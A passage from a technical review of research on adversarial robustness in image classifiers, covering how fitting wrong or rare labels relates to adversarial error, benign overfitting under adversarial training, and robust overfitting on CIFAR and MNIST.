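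With 100 balls, 1% label noise, $c_2=0.9$ and $\delta=0.05$, the theorem requires $100/(0.01\times0.9)\times\ln 2{,}000$, or about 84,500 samples. Roughly 845 of them have wrong labels, an average of 7.6 in each ball. The average must be well above one because random flips fall unevenly. With an average of one per ball, about 37 of the 100 balls would have none. Since $c_1$ is at least 0.9, an attacker can fool any interpolating classifier on at least 90% of inputs, even though a classifier that is wrong only at those 845 points has zero clean error.

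### Label noise added to MNIST

Sanyal and colleagues tested the idea on a deliberately simple problem. They took one MNIST image of a 0 and one of a 1, and made 4,000 training samples by adding random pixel noise to one or the other. After flipping a chosen share of the labels, they trained a network with four fully connected layers, aiming for zero training error. They attacked the network with 400 steps of PGD at a perturbation budget of 64/255.

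When the pixel noise was weak, samples of a class were nearly identical, and the network could not fit the flipped labels. Its training error stayed high, but its clean and adversarial test errors were low. Stronger pixel noise made each sample distinct enough for the network to memorise. Training error then fell to zero, test error rose, and adversarial error rose more. With a pixel-noise variance of 1, clean error stayed very close to zero over a range of label-noise rates while adversarial error jumped. The weak-noise runs serve as a control because their training set also contained wrong labels, but the network never fitted them and remained robust.

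At iteration 20, the network had learned the correctly labelled samples but not the flipped ones. PGD found far fewer adversarial examples then than at iteration 160, when the network had fitted both. Sanyal and colleagues also plotted the activations of the last hidden layer in two dimensions. In the plot, most of the attacked 0s that the network classified as 1s lay close to training 0s mislabelled as 1s. Early stopping, which other researchers have used as a defence, may therefore work partly by preventing the network from fitting wrong labels.

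Networks with four convolutional layers were trained for 60 epochs on the full MNIST dataset, with random labels given to varying shares of the training set. As that share grew, the error under a 20-step PGD attack rose sharply, while the clean error rose much more slowly. These networks all had standard training. Adversarial training leaves many mislabelled samples unfitted, so the same share of random labels may not raise the adversarial error as much.

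### A guarantee for any distribution of data

Sanyal's theorem assumes that the data contain dense balls and that each ball contains a single class. Nobody has shown that real image datasets have such balls. Paleka and Sanyal (2022) removed both assumptions in *A Law of Adversarial Risk, Interpolation, and Label Noise*. They especially doubted the single-class assumption, because CIFAR-10 images from different classes are not much further apart than images from the same class.

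Their theorem starts from any bounded region $C$ that holds a share $\mu(C)$ of the data. Let $N$ be the smallest number of balls of radius $\epsilon/2$ that cover it. If

$$n\ge\frac{8N}{\mu(C)\,\eta}\ln\frac{2N}{\delta}$$

then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every interpolating classifier has an adversarial error of at least $\mu(C)/4$. The proof finds dense balls instead of assuming them:

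1. With two classes, one of them makes up at least half of the data in $C$. Keep only that class.
2. Cover $C$ with $N$ balls and discard every ball that holds less than $1/(2N)$ of the class. The discarded balls hold less than half of it in total, so the remaining ones hold at least half.
3. A training sample of this class lands in a given remaining ball with a flipped label with probability at least $\eta/(2N)$. For the stated $n$, each of these balls very probably contains a wrong label.
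4. Every input in such a ball is within $\epsilon$ of a wrong label. The exposed share is at least half of a half of $\mu(C)$.

The new formula is more general, but its guarantee is weaker. For the example with 100 balls holding 90% of the data, it requires about 737,000 samples and guarantees an adversarial error of only 22.5%.

The requirement cannot be met for real images, because the number of balls grows exponentially with the number of pixels. For MNIST, whose images have 784 pixels, Paleka and Sanyal estimate that a budget of 0.2 would require about $10^{784}$ samples to explain an effect that Sanyal's experiments had already found with 50,000. The estimate is rough (an exact count of the boxes gives about $10^{548}$), but no such refinement could bring the number close to 50,000.

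Real pictures might occupy a small part of pixel space with far fewer dimensions. Paleka and Sanyal checked this with earlier results for CIFAR-10, in which the adversarial error was about 80% both at 70% label noise with a budget of 0.001 and at 10% noise with a budget of 0.004. If the data had $k$ dimensions, making the budget four times as large would offset a $4^k$-fold reduction in wrong labels. Here it offset a sevenfold reduction, so $k$ would be about 1.4, which is far too low for photographs.

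The distances between images are also evidence against the theorem as an explanation. Two different photographs of crabs will nearly always differ in at least one pixel by more than the usual CIFAR budget of 8/255, so hardly any test image, apart from near-duplicates, has a mislabelled training image within reach. Even in the simplified MNIST problem, two samples with pixel noise of variance 1 differ in some pixels by far more than 64/255. The attacker can't have been moving inputs all the way to the mislabelled samples, so fitting those samples must have changed the network's predictions over a much wider area.

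### What a network does around a fitted label

No general theorem can do much better. Paleka and Sanyal construct a counterexample on a sphere in $d$ dimensions, where the true label depends only on whether the first coordinate exceeds one half. Their classifier follows this rule everywhere except at the training samples, where it returns the label each sample was given. It interpolates $1.01^d$ samples at any noise rate below 100%, yet its adversarial error tends to zero as $d$ grows, for any Euclidean budget below 1/4. Random points on a high-dimensional sphere are almost perpendicular, and therefore about 1.4 apart, so an attacker can rarely reach a wrong label from a test input. When $d$ is 3,072, the number of colour values in a CIFAR image, $1.01^d$ is about 19 trillion.

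Whether a fitted wrong label does damage therefore depends on which interpolating function training produces. Infinitely many functions fit the same data, and a learner's inductive bias is its tendency to arrive at some of them rather than others. A network does not produce isolated single-point exceptions like those in the counterexample.

Paleka and Sanyal illustrate the difference with data on a horizontal line in a plane. One classifier makes an exception only at the mislabelled points, so an attacker has to move an input along the line to reach one. A second classifier makes T-shaped exceptions, which are just as narrow on the line but widen into a bar a short distance above it. A small upward push is enough to move any input beneath the bar into it. Both classifiers fit the same data and have essentially the same clean error, because no data lie above the line. With about $1/\eta$ samples,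 the first classifier's adversarial error is proportional to the attacker's budget, while the second's stays large however small the budget is.

To test this, they trained a one-hidden-layer network with 1,000 units on 50 points in three dimensions. The label depended on the first coordinate, and the third hardly varied, so the points lay close to a plane. With 10% of the labels flipped, the network fitted every label, including the wrong ones. At a distance of 0.04 from the plane along the third coordinate, it predicted the same class almost everywhere, and which class depended on the side of the plane. An attacker could therefore change the prediction for practically every input by moving it 0.04 off the plane in the right direction. Steps of the same size within the plane would have worked only close to the flipped points. The pattern recurred in three runs, but an experiment with 50 points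 is weak evidence about deep networks trained on photographs.

The way a model represents its inputs can also determine whether it can fit noise. Sanyal and colleagues construct data in short intervals around whole numbers and label each point by whether certain binary digits of the nearest whole number have an odd sum. A classifier built from such digit rules gives every point in an interval the same label, so it can't fit a flipped label inside one. With enough data, its best fit has no clean error and no adversarial error for perturbations smaller than 1/4. A classifier built from arbitrary intervals can fit every flipped label by cutting out a sliver around it. It reaches zero training error and zero clean error, but its adversarial error is at least 10%.

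For some simplified networks there is a proof that interpolating noise makes the function steep on average, and not just at isolated points. Dohmatob (2021), in *Fundamental tradeoffs between memorization and robustness*, measures robustness by $\mathfrak S(f)$, the root-mean-square size of the gradient of the output with respect to the input. The maximum gradient would be a poor measure, since a function may be extremely steep in a region so small that no input ever falls there. The result has the form

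$$\mathfrak S(f)\;\ge\;\big(\mathrm{err}^\star-\widehat{\mathrm{err}}(f)\big)\cdot\tilde\Omega\big(\sqrt{n'}\big)$$

- $\mathrm{err}^\star$ is the lowest test error that any function could reach, which is above zero only because the labels are noisy.
- $\widehat{\mathrm{err}}(f)$ is the training error. The bracket is positive when the model fits its training labels more closely than any function could predict new ones.
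- $n'$ is the number of training samples $n$ for most of the models covered, and $n$ divided by the number of hidden units for one type.

When $n'=n$, quadrupling the training set makes a model that fits the noise completely at least twice as steep, up to logarithmic factors. This result requires a realistic sample size, unlike Paleka and Sanyal's theorem. But it covers only two-layer networks in which training either adjusts only the output weights or barely moves the weights from their random starting values. Steepness is also only an indirect measure of adversarial error. Paleka and Sanyal conjecture that the number of samples needed to make ordinary networks with one hidden layer vulnerable grows only polynomially with the number of dimensions and units.

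### Wrong labels in the long tail

The location of wrong labels matters as much as their number. Flipping labels uniformly at random is close to the worst case. Paleka and Sanyal compare it with an attacker who places the mislabelled training points wherever they expose the most data. Random flips expose at least half as much data as the attacker does, if the budget for wrong labels is twice as large and the training set is larger by a logarithmic factor. Uniform noise is this harmful because it scatters wrong labels over all the dense regions.

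Noise confined to rare subpopulations is far less harmful. Paleka and Sanyal's Proposition 6 places $A$ common intervals and $B$ rare ones on a line, with gaps between them and $B$ much larger than $A$. Half of the data fall in the common intervals and half in the rare ones, evenly within each group, and the correct label is 0 everywhere. In one dataset, every label is flipped with probability $\eta$. In the other, only labels in the rare intervals are flipped, with probability $2\eta$, so the expected number of wrong labels is the same. For a training set whose size is proportional to $A$, up to logarithmic factors:

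- every classifier that interpolates the uniformly noisy dataset has an adversarial error of at least 1/8;
- some classifier interpolates the dataset with noise only in the tail and has an adversarial error of the order of $A/B$, again up to logarithmic factors.

The bound of 1/8 comes from applying the covering theorem to the common intervals, which hold half of the data. The other bound comes from the classifier that outputs 0 except at the mislabelled points. Each mislabelled point exposes at most part of one rare interval, which holds only $1/(2B)$ of the data.

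With 10 common intervals, a million rare ones, 1% noise, an attack budget of 0.1 and intervals half a unit long, the proof uses about 1.2 million samples, of which about 12,000 have wrong labels. Under uniform noise, about 600 wrong labels fall in each common interval, and an attacker can reach one from almost anywhere in it. This exposes nearly half of all data, much more than the guaranteed eighth. If the same 12,000 wrong labels are all in the tail, each exposes a stretch of at most 0.2 units, which holds 0.00002% of the data. Together they expose at most about 0.24%.

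The rare intervals closely resemble Feldman's rare subpopulations, since most of those in the example contain at most one training sample. A wrong label there affects very few test inputs, with or without an attack. But the proposition shows only that a robust interpolating classifier exists, and that classifier again makes exceptions at single points. A network that extends each fitted label over a wide area could expose many more inputs to attack.

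Paleka and Sanyal tested real labelling errors using versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 in which three people labelled each picture and the majority decided. About 9% of the CIFAR-10 labels and 40% of the CIFAR-100 labels were wrong. They trained ResNet34 networks to fit these labels exactly, and trained others on the original labels and on labels with uniform noise at the same rates. On both datasets, uniform noise reduced robustness to PGD attacks more than the human errors did. On CIFAR-10, the network trained on the human errors was almost as robust as the one trained on the original labels.

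The CIFAR-10 pictures that people had mislabelled also had higher average memorisation scores than their classes as a whole, as expected if human errors fall mostly in the tail. This fits Proposition 6, but the test does not isolate the tail as the cause. People also tend to confuse classes that look alike, on pictures that could belong to either. A network trained on clean labels may already be vulnerable around such pictures, in which case a wrong label there adds little vulnerability.

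### When adversarial training can fit noise safely

Results for linear models and small networks seem to conflict on whether fitting noise ruins robustness. *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* (Hao and Zhang, 2024) finds severe harm in linear regression, where the model predicts a number and the noise is error in the training values. The paper studies the shortest weight vector that fits all the data exactly. Under the usual conditions for benign overfitting, this vector's error on unaltered inputs tends to zero as data accumulate, but its error under any fixed attack budget grows without limit.

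The model can fit the noise by putting weight on many directions in which the inputs hardly vary. These weights barely affect predictions on ordinary inputs, but together they make the vector $\hat\theta$ very long. An attacker who moves the input by a distance $\alpha$ along $\hat\theta$ shifts the prediction by $\alpha\|\hat\theta\|$. Penalising long vectors, as ridge regression does, does not fully solve the problem. Under further conditions, either the error under attack still grows without limit, or the clean error becomes ever larger relative to that of the interpolating model. Hao and Zhang extend the finding of harm to wide two-layer networks whose weights stay near their starting values. None of these models had adversarial training.

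Peng and Yang (2026), in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, cover every method that interpolates, however it was trained. The true function in their setting is smooth but otherwise unknown. Interpolation adds the following term to the lowest achievable error under attack:

$$\int\mathbb E\,\max_{i:\,x_i\in B(x,\epsilon)}\big(|\xi_i|-t\big)_+^2\,dx$$

Here $\xi_i$ is the error in the $i$-th training value, and $t$ is how far the fitted function may deviate from the training values. For each input $x$, the term depends on the largest of these errors among training samples within the attacker's reach. It vanishes when no training samples are within reach or when $t$ is large enough that the model doesn't have to fit the noise. Adding data can make the problem worse, because more noisy samples come within reach.

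*Benign Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Linear Classification* (Chen, Cao and Gu, 2021) reaches the opposite conclusion for two clusters of points centred at $\mu$ and $-\mu$, with a small share of labels flipped. As the dimension $d$ grows, the error of an adversarially trained linear classifier under attack can approach the noise rate. No classifier could be expected to do much better, because the test labels contain the same noise. In simulations with 50 training samples and 10% noise, the training error was zero in every setting. The adversarial error fell to about 10% when the length of $\mu$ grew as $d^{0.3}$ or $d^{0.4}$, but with $d^{0.2}$ it eventually rose again.

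Wang, Zhang and Arora (2024), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, extend this to two-layer networks. They object that Chen and colleagues never showed a small training error under attack, and prove that it reaches zero in their own setting. The network thus fits each wrong label throughout the neighbourhood the attacker may use. In their experiments with 100 training samples and 10% noise, robust training accuracy was 100%, and robust test error settled near 10%.

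These neighbourhoods do no harm because they are almost empty of other data. In one of the experiments, the inputs had 1,000 dimensions and the attacker could move them by 0.5, while two random samples were about 45 apart. The theorems of Chen and colleagues and of Wang and colleagues guarantee this isolation by requiring the number of dimensions to exceed a multiple of the square of the number of training samples. CIFAR-10 has only 3,072 dimensions, while the square of its 50,000 training samples is 2.5 billion. Wang and colleagues see no conflict between their result and robust overfitting on real images, because the result holds only for a particular kind of data and a limited attack budget.

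Chen and colleagues' result differs from Hao and Zhang's partly because it assumes little noise, and Hao and Zhang accept that the two results are consistent for that reason. The type of error also matters. An attacker makes a classifier wrong only by pushing the input across the boundary, which is harder when clusters are widely separated, whereas in regression every shift in the prediction adds to the error.

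In a similar result for transformers, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) prove in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* that simplified vision transformers can reach nearly zero training loss under attack and still have low robust test error. The result is less relevant to wrong labels than the title suggests, because every label in their data is correct and the noise consists of random image patches unrelated to the class.

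| Work | Learner | What is noisy | Key condition | Result under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hao and Zhang | Shortest linear fit, no adversarial training | Training values | Noise above a threshold | Error grows without limit |
| Peng and Yang | Any interpolating regression | Training values | Noisy samples within the attacker's reach | Error above the best possible |
| Chen and colleagues | Adversarially trained linear classifier | Labels | Far more dimensions than samples, little noise | Error near the noise rate |
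| Wang and colleagues | Adversarially trained two-layer network | Labels | Far more dimensions than samples, little noise | Error near the noise rate |
| Zhang and colleagues | Adversarially trained simplified transformer | Image patches only | Strong signal, moderate budget | Error near zero |

### Correct but rare labels

None of these theorems shows that fitting a correct label must make a classifier vulnerable. If inputs from different classes are always more than twice the perturbation budget apart, a classifier that gives every point the correct label of the nearest possible input fits all the correct labels and resists every attack within the budget, however rare some of the samples are. Similarly, in Hao and Zhang's regression model, an interpolating fit to noise-free data is robust, and Peng and Yang's extra term disappears when the training values contain no errors. Dohmatob's bound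 also depends on noisy labels. As a partial exception, Konstantin Donhauser and colleagues showed in 2021 that in some linear models an exact fit is less robust than a regularised fit, even without noise.

The role of inductive bias does carry over. A network fits an isolated label by changing its predictions over some area around the example, whether or not the label is right. If memorising the lobster against a cluttered background extends the area classified as lobster into a region full of crabs, an attacker can use that area in the same way as the area around a mislabelled crab.

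Proposition 6 suggests that the damage depends on how much other data lies nearby. An atypical lobster unlike anything else in the dataset should expose very little, but one that closely resembles a crab could expose many crabs. Both would have high memorisation scores, so a researcher can't use the score to identify which atypical samples are dangerous to fit.

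## Which rare samples adversarial training fits, and when

During adversarial training, a network learns typical samples early and hard ones late or not at all. Large networks eventually fit nearly every training image, including the atypical ones, but their robust accuracy on test images falls as they do.

### One training run from start to finish

A common training schedule for the CIFAR datasets lasts 200 epochs. The learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, starts at 0.1 and drops to a tenth of its previous value at epochs 100 and 150. Lee and colleagues tracked the 10,000 easiest and the 10,000 hardest CIFAR-10 pictures through a PGD adversarial training run with a drop at epoch 100. The network had learned the easy pictures by then, and its accuracy on them did not change afterwards. At the drop, robust training accuracy on the hard pictures began to rise, and robust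 test accuracy began to fall rapidly. In adversarial training, both the rise and the fall were steeper with larger perturbation budgets. In standard training, test accuracy fell only marginally after the drop.

Lee and colleagues also trained one network with the 5,000 hardest pictures and another without them. The first reached up to 100% robust accuracy on those pictures and the second 0%. A network that had never trained on the 5,000 easiest pictures still classified many of them correctly under attack. Lee and colleagues had picked the hard pictures because networks kept getting them wrong, which partly explains the 0%. The 100% is more informative because it shows that the network can assign these labels throughout the box around each picture.

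The fall in test robust accuracy is called robust overfitting, and Rice, Wong and Kolter found it on every dataset they tried (*Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, 2020). SVHN, in the table, is a dataset of photographed house numbers.

| Dataset | Perturbation budget | Peak robust accuracy | Final robust accuracy | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% | 6.6 |
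| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% | 8.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% | 6.7 |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% | 22.8 |

The ImageNet figure is the least certain, because robust accuracy there swung by about nine points over the last five epochs.

On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy peaked shortly after the first learning-rate drop and then declined. When Rice and colleagues lowered the learning rate more gradually, the curves were smoother and the peak was lower, but robust accuracy still declined afterwards, so the drop is not the underlying cause. Wider networks reached higher peaks and then lost robustness too. Stopping at the peak avoids this loss but lowers accuracy on atypical samples.

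### Accuracy gained and robustness lost

Xu and colleagues used memorisation scores to track atypical samples during PGD training on CIFAR-100. They trained a ResNet-18, which is a fairly small network, and a much wider one called WRN28. After 200 epochs, both correctly classified nearly all the atypical training samples when these were unaltered. Under attack, the ResNet-18 classified about 80% of them correctly and the WRN28 nearly 100%. On atypical test samples, clean accuracy rose to about 40%, but robust accuracy stayed near 10%.

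The coupling Feldman describes between a memorised training sample and similar test samples holds fairly well for clean predictions but hardly at all for robust ones. The network is robust to attacks on the training image but not to attacks on similar test images.

Xu and colleagues also compared two checkpoints, or saved copies of the weights, from a 160-epoch run of the ResNet-18. The network was most robust around epoch 80, just after the first learning-rate drop, and most accurate in the last epochs.

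| CIFAR-100 test samples | Clean accuracy, most robust checkpoint | Clean accuracy, most accurate checkpoint | Robust accuracy, most robust checkpoint | Robust accuracy, most accurate checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 56.9% | 57.8% | 27.4% | 21.9% |
| Typical | 90.6% | 88.3% | 59.0% | 51.0% |
| Atypical | 29.5% | 40.1% | 7.7% | 8.3% |

Between the two checkpoints, clean accuracy rose by 10.6 points on atypical samples but by only 0.9 points overall, partly because the network got worse at typical samples. The loss of robustness also came from the typical samples, on which robust accuracy fell by eight points. Robust accuracy on atypical samples was already so low that it barely changed.

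The size of this trade-off depends on the attack and the dataset. Under AutoAttack, the same two checkpoints had robust accuracies of 23.6% and 20.2%, a difference of 3.4 points instead of 5.5. On Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, clean accuracy rose from 56.3% to 58.2% and robust accuracy under PGD fell from 32.3% to 30.5%. Xu and colleagues list identical figures for both checkpoints of the WRN28 on CIFAR-100, so the CIFAR-100 comparison depends on one architecture.

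Even the small gain in overall clean accuracy is uncertain. In *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*, Dong, Xu and colleagues (2021) also trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100. Between its most robust checkpoint and its final one, clean accuracy went from 57.54% to 57.51%, while robust accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 24.72% to 19.34%. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy rose from 83.75% to 84.82%, while robust accuracy fell from 47.74% to 41.84%.

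Xu and colleagues say that accuracy on typical test samples starts to fall after epoch 100 of their 200-epoch run, when the network begins to fit more atypical samples. But the settings they list for that run put the first learning-rate drop at epoch 150. Either the listed settings are wrong or the network began to fit more atypical samples before the learning rate dropped.

### Samples that stay unfitted

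Sanyal and colleagues reached an apparently opposite conclusion, that adversarial training avoids memorising rare samples and some wrong labels. They compared ResNet-50 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with three perturbation budgets, which limit the Euclidean length of the whole change to a picture rather than the change to each colour value. Both accuracies are for unaltered pictures.

| Accuracy on | Standard training (budget 0) | Budget 0.25 | Budget 1.0 |
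|---|---|---|---|
| Training set | 99.98% | 97.23% | 86.03% |
| Test set | 95.25% | 92.77% | 81.62% |

At a budget of 1.0, the network misclassifies about 7,000 of the 50,000 training pictures even without an attack. Training accuracy is 13.95 points lower than with standard training, and test accuracy is 13.63 points lower. Feldman's theory predicts this pattern if the unfitted pictures are mostly rare ones with counterparts in the test set, but a network that had become worse at every kind of picture would show it too.

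Two further checks support the rare-sample explanation. The CIFAR-10 training pictures that a standard network classified correctly but an adversarially trained one misclassified had higher memorisation scores than their classes as a whole. Sanyal and colleagues also took test pictures that adversarial training had caused the network to misclassify, and searched by hand through the ten most influential misclassified training pictures for each. They found pairs of nearly identical training and test pictures that a standard network classifies correctly and an adversarially trained one misclassifies. These pairs illustrate the mechanism, but a hand search can't show how much of the lost accuracy that mechanism explains.

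In a two-dimensional example, misclassifying some rare samples makes room for a wider margin around common ones. The data fill circles of different sizes, each belonging to one of two classes, and the small circles represent rare subpopulations. Standard training classifies every circle correctly but draws the boundary very close to many of them. Adversarial training misclassifies some of the small circles and leaves a wider margin around the circles it classifies correctly.

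The evidence on wrong labels is more mixed than the paper's wording suggests. Sanyal and colleagues found mislabelled MNIST and CIFAR-10 pictures among the training errors of adversarially trained networks, and standard training had fitted those wrong labels. Inspecting errors can't reveal the wrong labels that a network did fit, but their MNIST experiment lets us count them, because they gave random labels to 15% of the training set. A network with standard training fitted all of the random labels. An adversarially trained network misclassified 997 training pictures, 994 of which had random labels.

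So almost every sample that this adversarially trained network rejected had a random label. However, about 9,000 of MNIST's 60,000 training pictures had random labels, and the network's predictions matched roughly 8,000 of those labels. About a tenth of the random labels would be right by chance, so the network fitted around seven in eight of the wrong ones.

### Network size, budget and training length

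The number of samples a network leaves unfitted depends strongly on its size. In *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, Lee and Chung (2026) trained 60 networks for each of several architectures on CIFAR-10, using six robust training methods and ten random seeds. They examined each network at its peak robust accuracy, before robust overfitting set in, and called the images that the networks consistently got wrong "robustly unlearnable".

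| Architecture, smallest first | Consistently wrong under PGD training | Wrong in all 60 networks |
|---|---|---|
| MobileNet-V2 | 13,898 | 8,979 |
| ResNet-18 | 8,360 | 5,217 |
| WRN-28-10 | 2,816 | 1,697 |
| WRN-34-10 | 2,608 | 1,559 |

The smallest network fails on 28% of the training set and the largest on 5%. Lee and Chung conclude that the cause is limited capacity rather than corrupted data. The counts show that most of the "unlearnable" pictures are hard examples that some network can learn. They do not show that the labels are right, because larger networks are also better at fitting wrong labels.

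Network size cannot explain why Sanyal and colleagues' ResNet-50 left samples unfitted while Xu and colleagues' ResNet-18 fitted them, though, since the ResNet-50 has more layers. The attack budget does not obviously explain the difference either. A larger budget leaves more samples unfitted, but Xu and colleagues' attacker is not clearly weaker. It can move a CIFAR picture a Euclidean distance of about 1.74 by changing all 3,072 colour values by 8/255, if the values run from 0 to 1. That is further than Sanyal and colleagues' larger budget of 1.0 allows, although their attacker can concentrate the whole change on a few pixels.

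Training length is the most likely explanation. Lee and Chung's ResNet-18 networks consistently failed on a sixth of CIFAR-10 when their robust accuracy peaked. Xu and colleagues trained the same type of network well past its peak on CIFAR-100, which has more atypical samples, and it reached over 99% clean and 85% robust accuracy on the training set. Many rare samples will therefore be unfitted near the peak, but most will be fitted if training continues well beyond it. If Sanyal and colleagues stopped training near the peak, the two sets of results agree.

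Longer training makes little difference if the network is too small. Dong, Liu and Shang (2021), in *Label Noise in Adversarial Training*, trained networks of several widths on CIFAR-10 with a constant learning rate for far more epochs than usual. The robust test error of a small network fell steadily throughout, with no sign of robust overfitting. In a medium-sized network, robust error fell and then rose. In a larger one, it fell early, then rose, and began to fall again after about 1,000 epochs. Rice and colleagues had found a gap between peak and final robustness at every width they show, but over much shorter runs.

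### Random labels

Random labels most directly test whether a network has the capacity to memorise adversarial images, because the rest of the data doesn't help predict those labels. Dong, Xu and colleagues randomised every label in CIFAR-10 and trained a WRN-28-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255. Standard training can fit such labels easily. PGD adversarial training failed to converge on them, although it reached almost 100% robust training accuracy with the true labels. TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, reached nearly 100% training accuracy on both clean and adversarial images with the random labels.

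The network therefore has enough capacity to hold 50,000 arbitrary labels, each over a whole box, and PGD training fails for another reason. TRADES minimises

$$L(f(x),y)+\beta\max_{x'}\mathrm{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(x')\big)$$

where $L$ is the ordinary loss on the unaltered picture $x$, and the second term measures how far the network's output changes when an attacker moves $x$ to $x'$. The constant $\beta$ sets the balance between them. Early in training the ordinary loss dominates. During the first 25 epochs or so, clean training accuracy rises while robust accuracy does not, so the network first memorises each label at a single point and only later extends it over the box. PGD training asks for the whole box from the start.

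Dong, Xu and colleagues trace the failure to unstable gradients. Let $J$ be the worst-case loss that PGD training minimises, and compare its gradient at two nearby settings of the weights, $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$:

$$\|\nabla J(\theta_1)-\nabla J(\theta_2)\|\le\|\nabla L(\theta_1)-\nabla L(\theta_2)\|+2\epsilon K$$

Here $K$ limits how fast the gradient changes as the picture changes. At each setting of the weights, the worst-case picture lies within $\epsilon$ of the original, so replacing it with the original changes the gradient by at most $\epsilon K$. Doing this at both settings gives $2\epsilon K$. As the two settings approach each other, the first term on the right shrinks towards zero but the second does not. A small weight update can therefore switch the attack to a different part of the box and change the direction of the next update.

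The inequality shows only that instability is possible, but measurements confirmed it. Small changes in the weights caused abrupt changes in the gradient of PGD training, and the gradient's direction on the same data varied more between successive epochs than with TRADES. Changing the architecture, the optimiser, the number of attack steps or the budget did not make PGD training converge. It did converge when Dong, Xu and colleagues started with the ordinary loss and gradually replaced it with the worst-case loss.

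Completely random labels are a much harsher test than any real dataset. With partly random labels, PGD training still converged up to a certain level of noise, and the gap between training and test accuracy grew steadily as the noise increased. This agrees with the MNIST experiment, in which a network fitted most of the wrong labels at 15% noise. On real data, typical samples may give the network the stable start that TRADES gets from its ordinary loss, allowing PGD training to fit the atypical samples afterwards.

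### Hard samples as the cause of robust overfitting

Robust accuracy falls while the network fits hard samples, but this does not prove that fitting them causes the fall. Lee and Chung tested this by replacing up to 20% of the learnable pictures in a CIFAR-10 training set with unlearnable ones. The more they replaced, the wider the gap between training and test robust accuracy became. *Data Quality Matters For Adversarial Training* (2021) reaches the same view by removing pictures instead. It reports almost no robust overfitting when the network trains only on the highest-quality half of the data, whereas removing pictures at random does not help.

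Lee and Chung also prove that a few unlearnable samples can ruin robustness in a simplified two-layer network. Each artificial picture consists of patches, one carrying a signal of strength $\alpha$ and the rest random noise. Most pictures carry a signal that the network can represent. A handful carry a different signal, to which the network is blind by construction. Training then goes as follows:

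1. All the learnable pictures push the weights towards the signal they share, and the network picks it up quickly.
2. The loss on those pictures falls, so they contribute little to later updates.
3. The loss on the unlearnable pictures stays high. The network can reduce it only by recognising the particular noise in each one, and the updates gradually build weights that do so.
4. An attacker can now add a similar pattern to a new picture and outweigh the shared signal.

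The robust test error on learnable pictures tends to zero when the training set contains no unlearnable pictures. Including them raises the error to at least about one half, which is no better than guessing between the two classes.

The proof also gives the order of events. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, memorising the noise takes longer than learning the shared signal by a factor of

$$N\left(\frac{\alpha}{\sigma_n\sqrt d}\right)^3$$

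where $N$ is the number of training pictures and $\sigma_n\sqrt d$ is the typical length of a noise patch. The factor $N$ appears because every learnable picture pushes the weights towards the shared signal, while the noise in a picture belongs to that picture alone. If the signal is as strong as the noise, memorisation takes about $N$ times as long. If it is half as strong, the factor falls to $N/8$.

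Like the theorems on benign overfitting, this one requires roughly as many dimensions as the square of the number of samples, which is more than real pictures have. Its result is pessimistic because it assumes a strong attacker, who can change each input value by more than the standard deviation of the noise. This is enough to add a memorised noise pattern to a new picture. Wang and colleagues' experiments used a much weaker attacker.

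### Labels that do not suit attacked pictures

Other explanations attribute the problem to the labels rather than the pictures. Adversarial training trains the network to be fully confident in one class at every point in the box. Dong, Xu and colleagues argue that this is unreasonable for pictures near the boundary between classes, whose attacked versions should have less certain labels. A network that memorises the overconfident labels late in training loses robustness. Unlike Sanyal and colleagues, Dong, Xu and colleagues do not claim that the dataset's own labels are wrong.

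They offer two pieces of evidence. The first is that robust overfitting did not occur at small budgets, which keep the attacked pictures close to the originals. The second is that networks agree about which samples are hard. The rank correlation of the losses (Kendall's coefficient) was 0.85 between two networks that differed only in their random seed, so they ranked about 92% of all pairs of pictures in the same order. An appendix to *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* gives 0.78 for two different architectures. It also shows some of the hardest pictures, which are difficult to recognise and may carry wrong labels. The agreement between networks shows that hardness is largely a property of the data, but any explanation based on hard samples would predict the same agreement.

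Dong, Liu and Shang go further and argue that the attack itself creates label noise. They treat the true label of a picture as a set of probabilities. An attack shifts these probabilities, for instance by making a crab look slightly more like a lobster, but adversarial training copies the original label unchanged. If the attacker knows the true probabilities, the share of wrong labels $p_e$ in the attacked training set satisfies, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

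$$p_e\ge\frac{\epsilon}{2}(1-q)\frac{\sigma_m}{L}-\frac{\epsilon^2}{4}\sigma_M-\sqrt{\frac{1}{2N}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}}$$

- $q$ is the quality of the data, meaning the average true probability of the assigned labels.
- $L$ limits how fast the true probability of a label changes with the input.
- $\sigma_m$ and $\sigma_M$ are the smallest and largest curvature of that probability within the attacker's reach.
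- $N$ is the number of training pictures.

For small budgets, the bound grows with $\epsilon$, and it is larger for lower-quality data. This matches the absence of robust overfitting at small budgets and on high-quality data. If every label is certain, $q$ equals 1 and the bound does not guarantee any noise. This is a limitation because a change of 8/255 rarely alters what a person sees, so the original label is still right for a typical picture.

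Their experiments separate the effect of the attacked pictures from that of the adversarial training process. They used an adversarially trained network to alter 5,000 CIFAR-10 pictures once, then gave a new network standard training on the fixed result. With a budget of 16/255, test error still rose late in training, whereas random pixel noise produced no rise even at 80/255. Attacked pictures that keep their original labels can therefore cause overfitting without an attack that adapts at every step. The late recovery in their thousand-epoch runs is consistent with this, because researchers had seen such a second descent in standard training mainly when many labels were wrong.

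An experiment by Lee and colleagues is hard to reconcile with the view that wrong labels are the main cause. They gave random labels to the 5,000 hardest CIFAR-10 pictures, a tenth of the training set, and repeated the adversarial training. Clean accuracy fell, but the curve of test robust accuracy hardly changed. Giving random labels to the 5,000 easiest pictures instead steadily lowered test robust accuracy. Correct labels on the hard pictures therefore seem to help robustness no more than random ones do. The result is still compatible with the view that these pictures already act like label noise under attack, whatever their labels.

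### The case against easy samples

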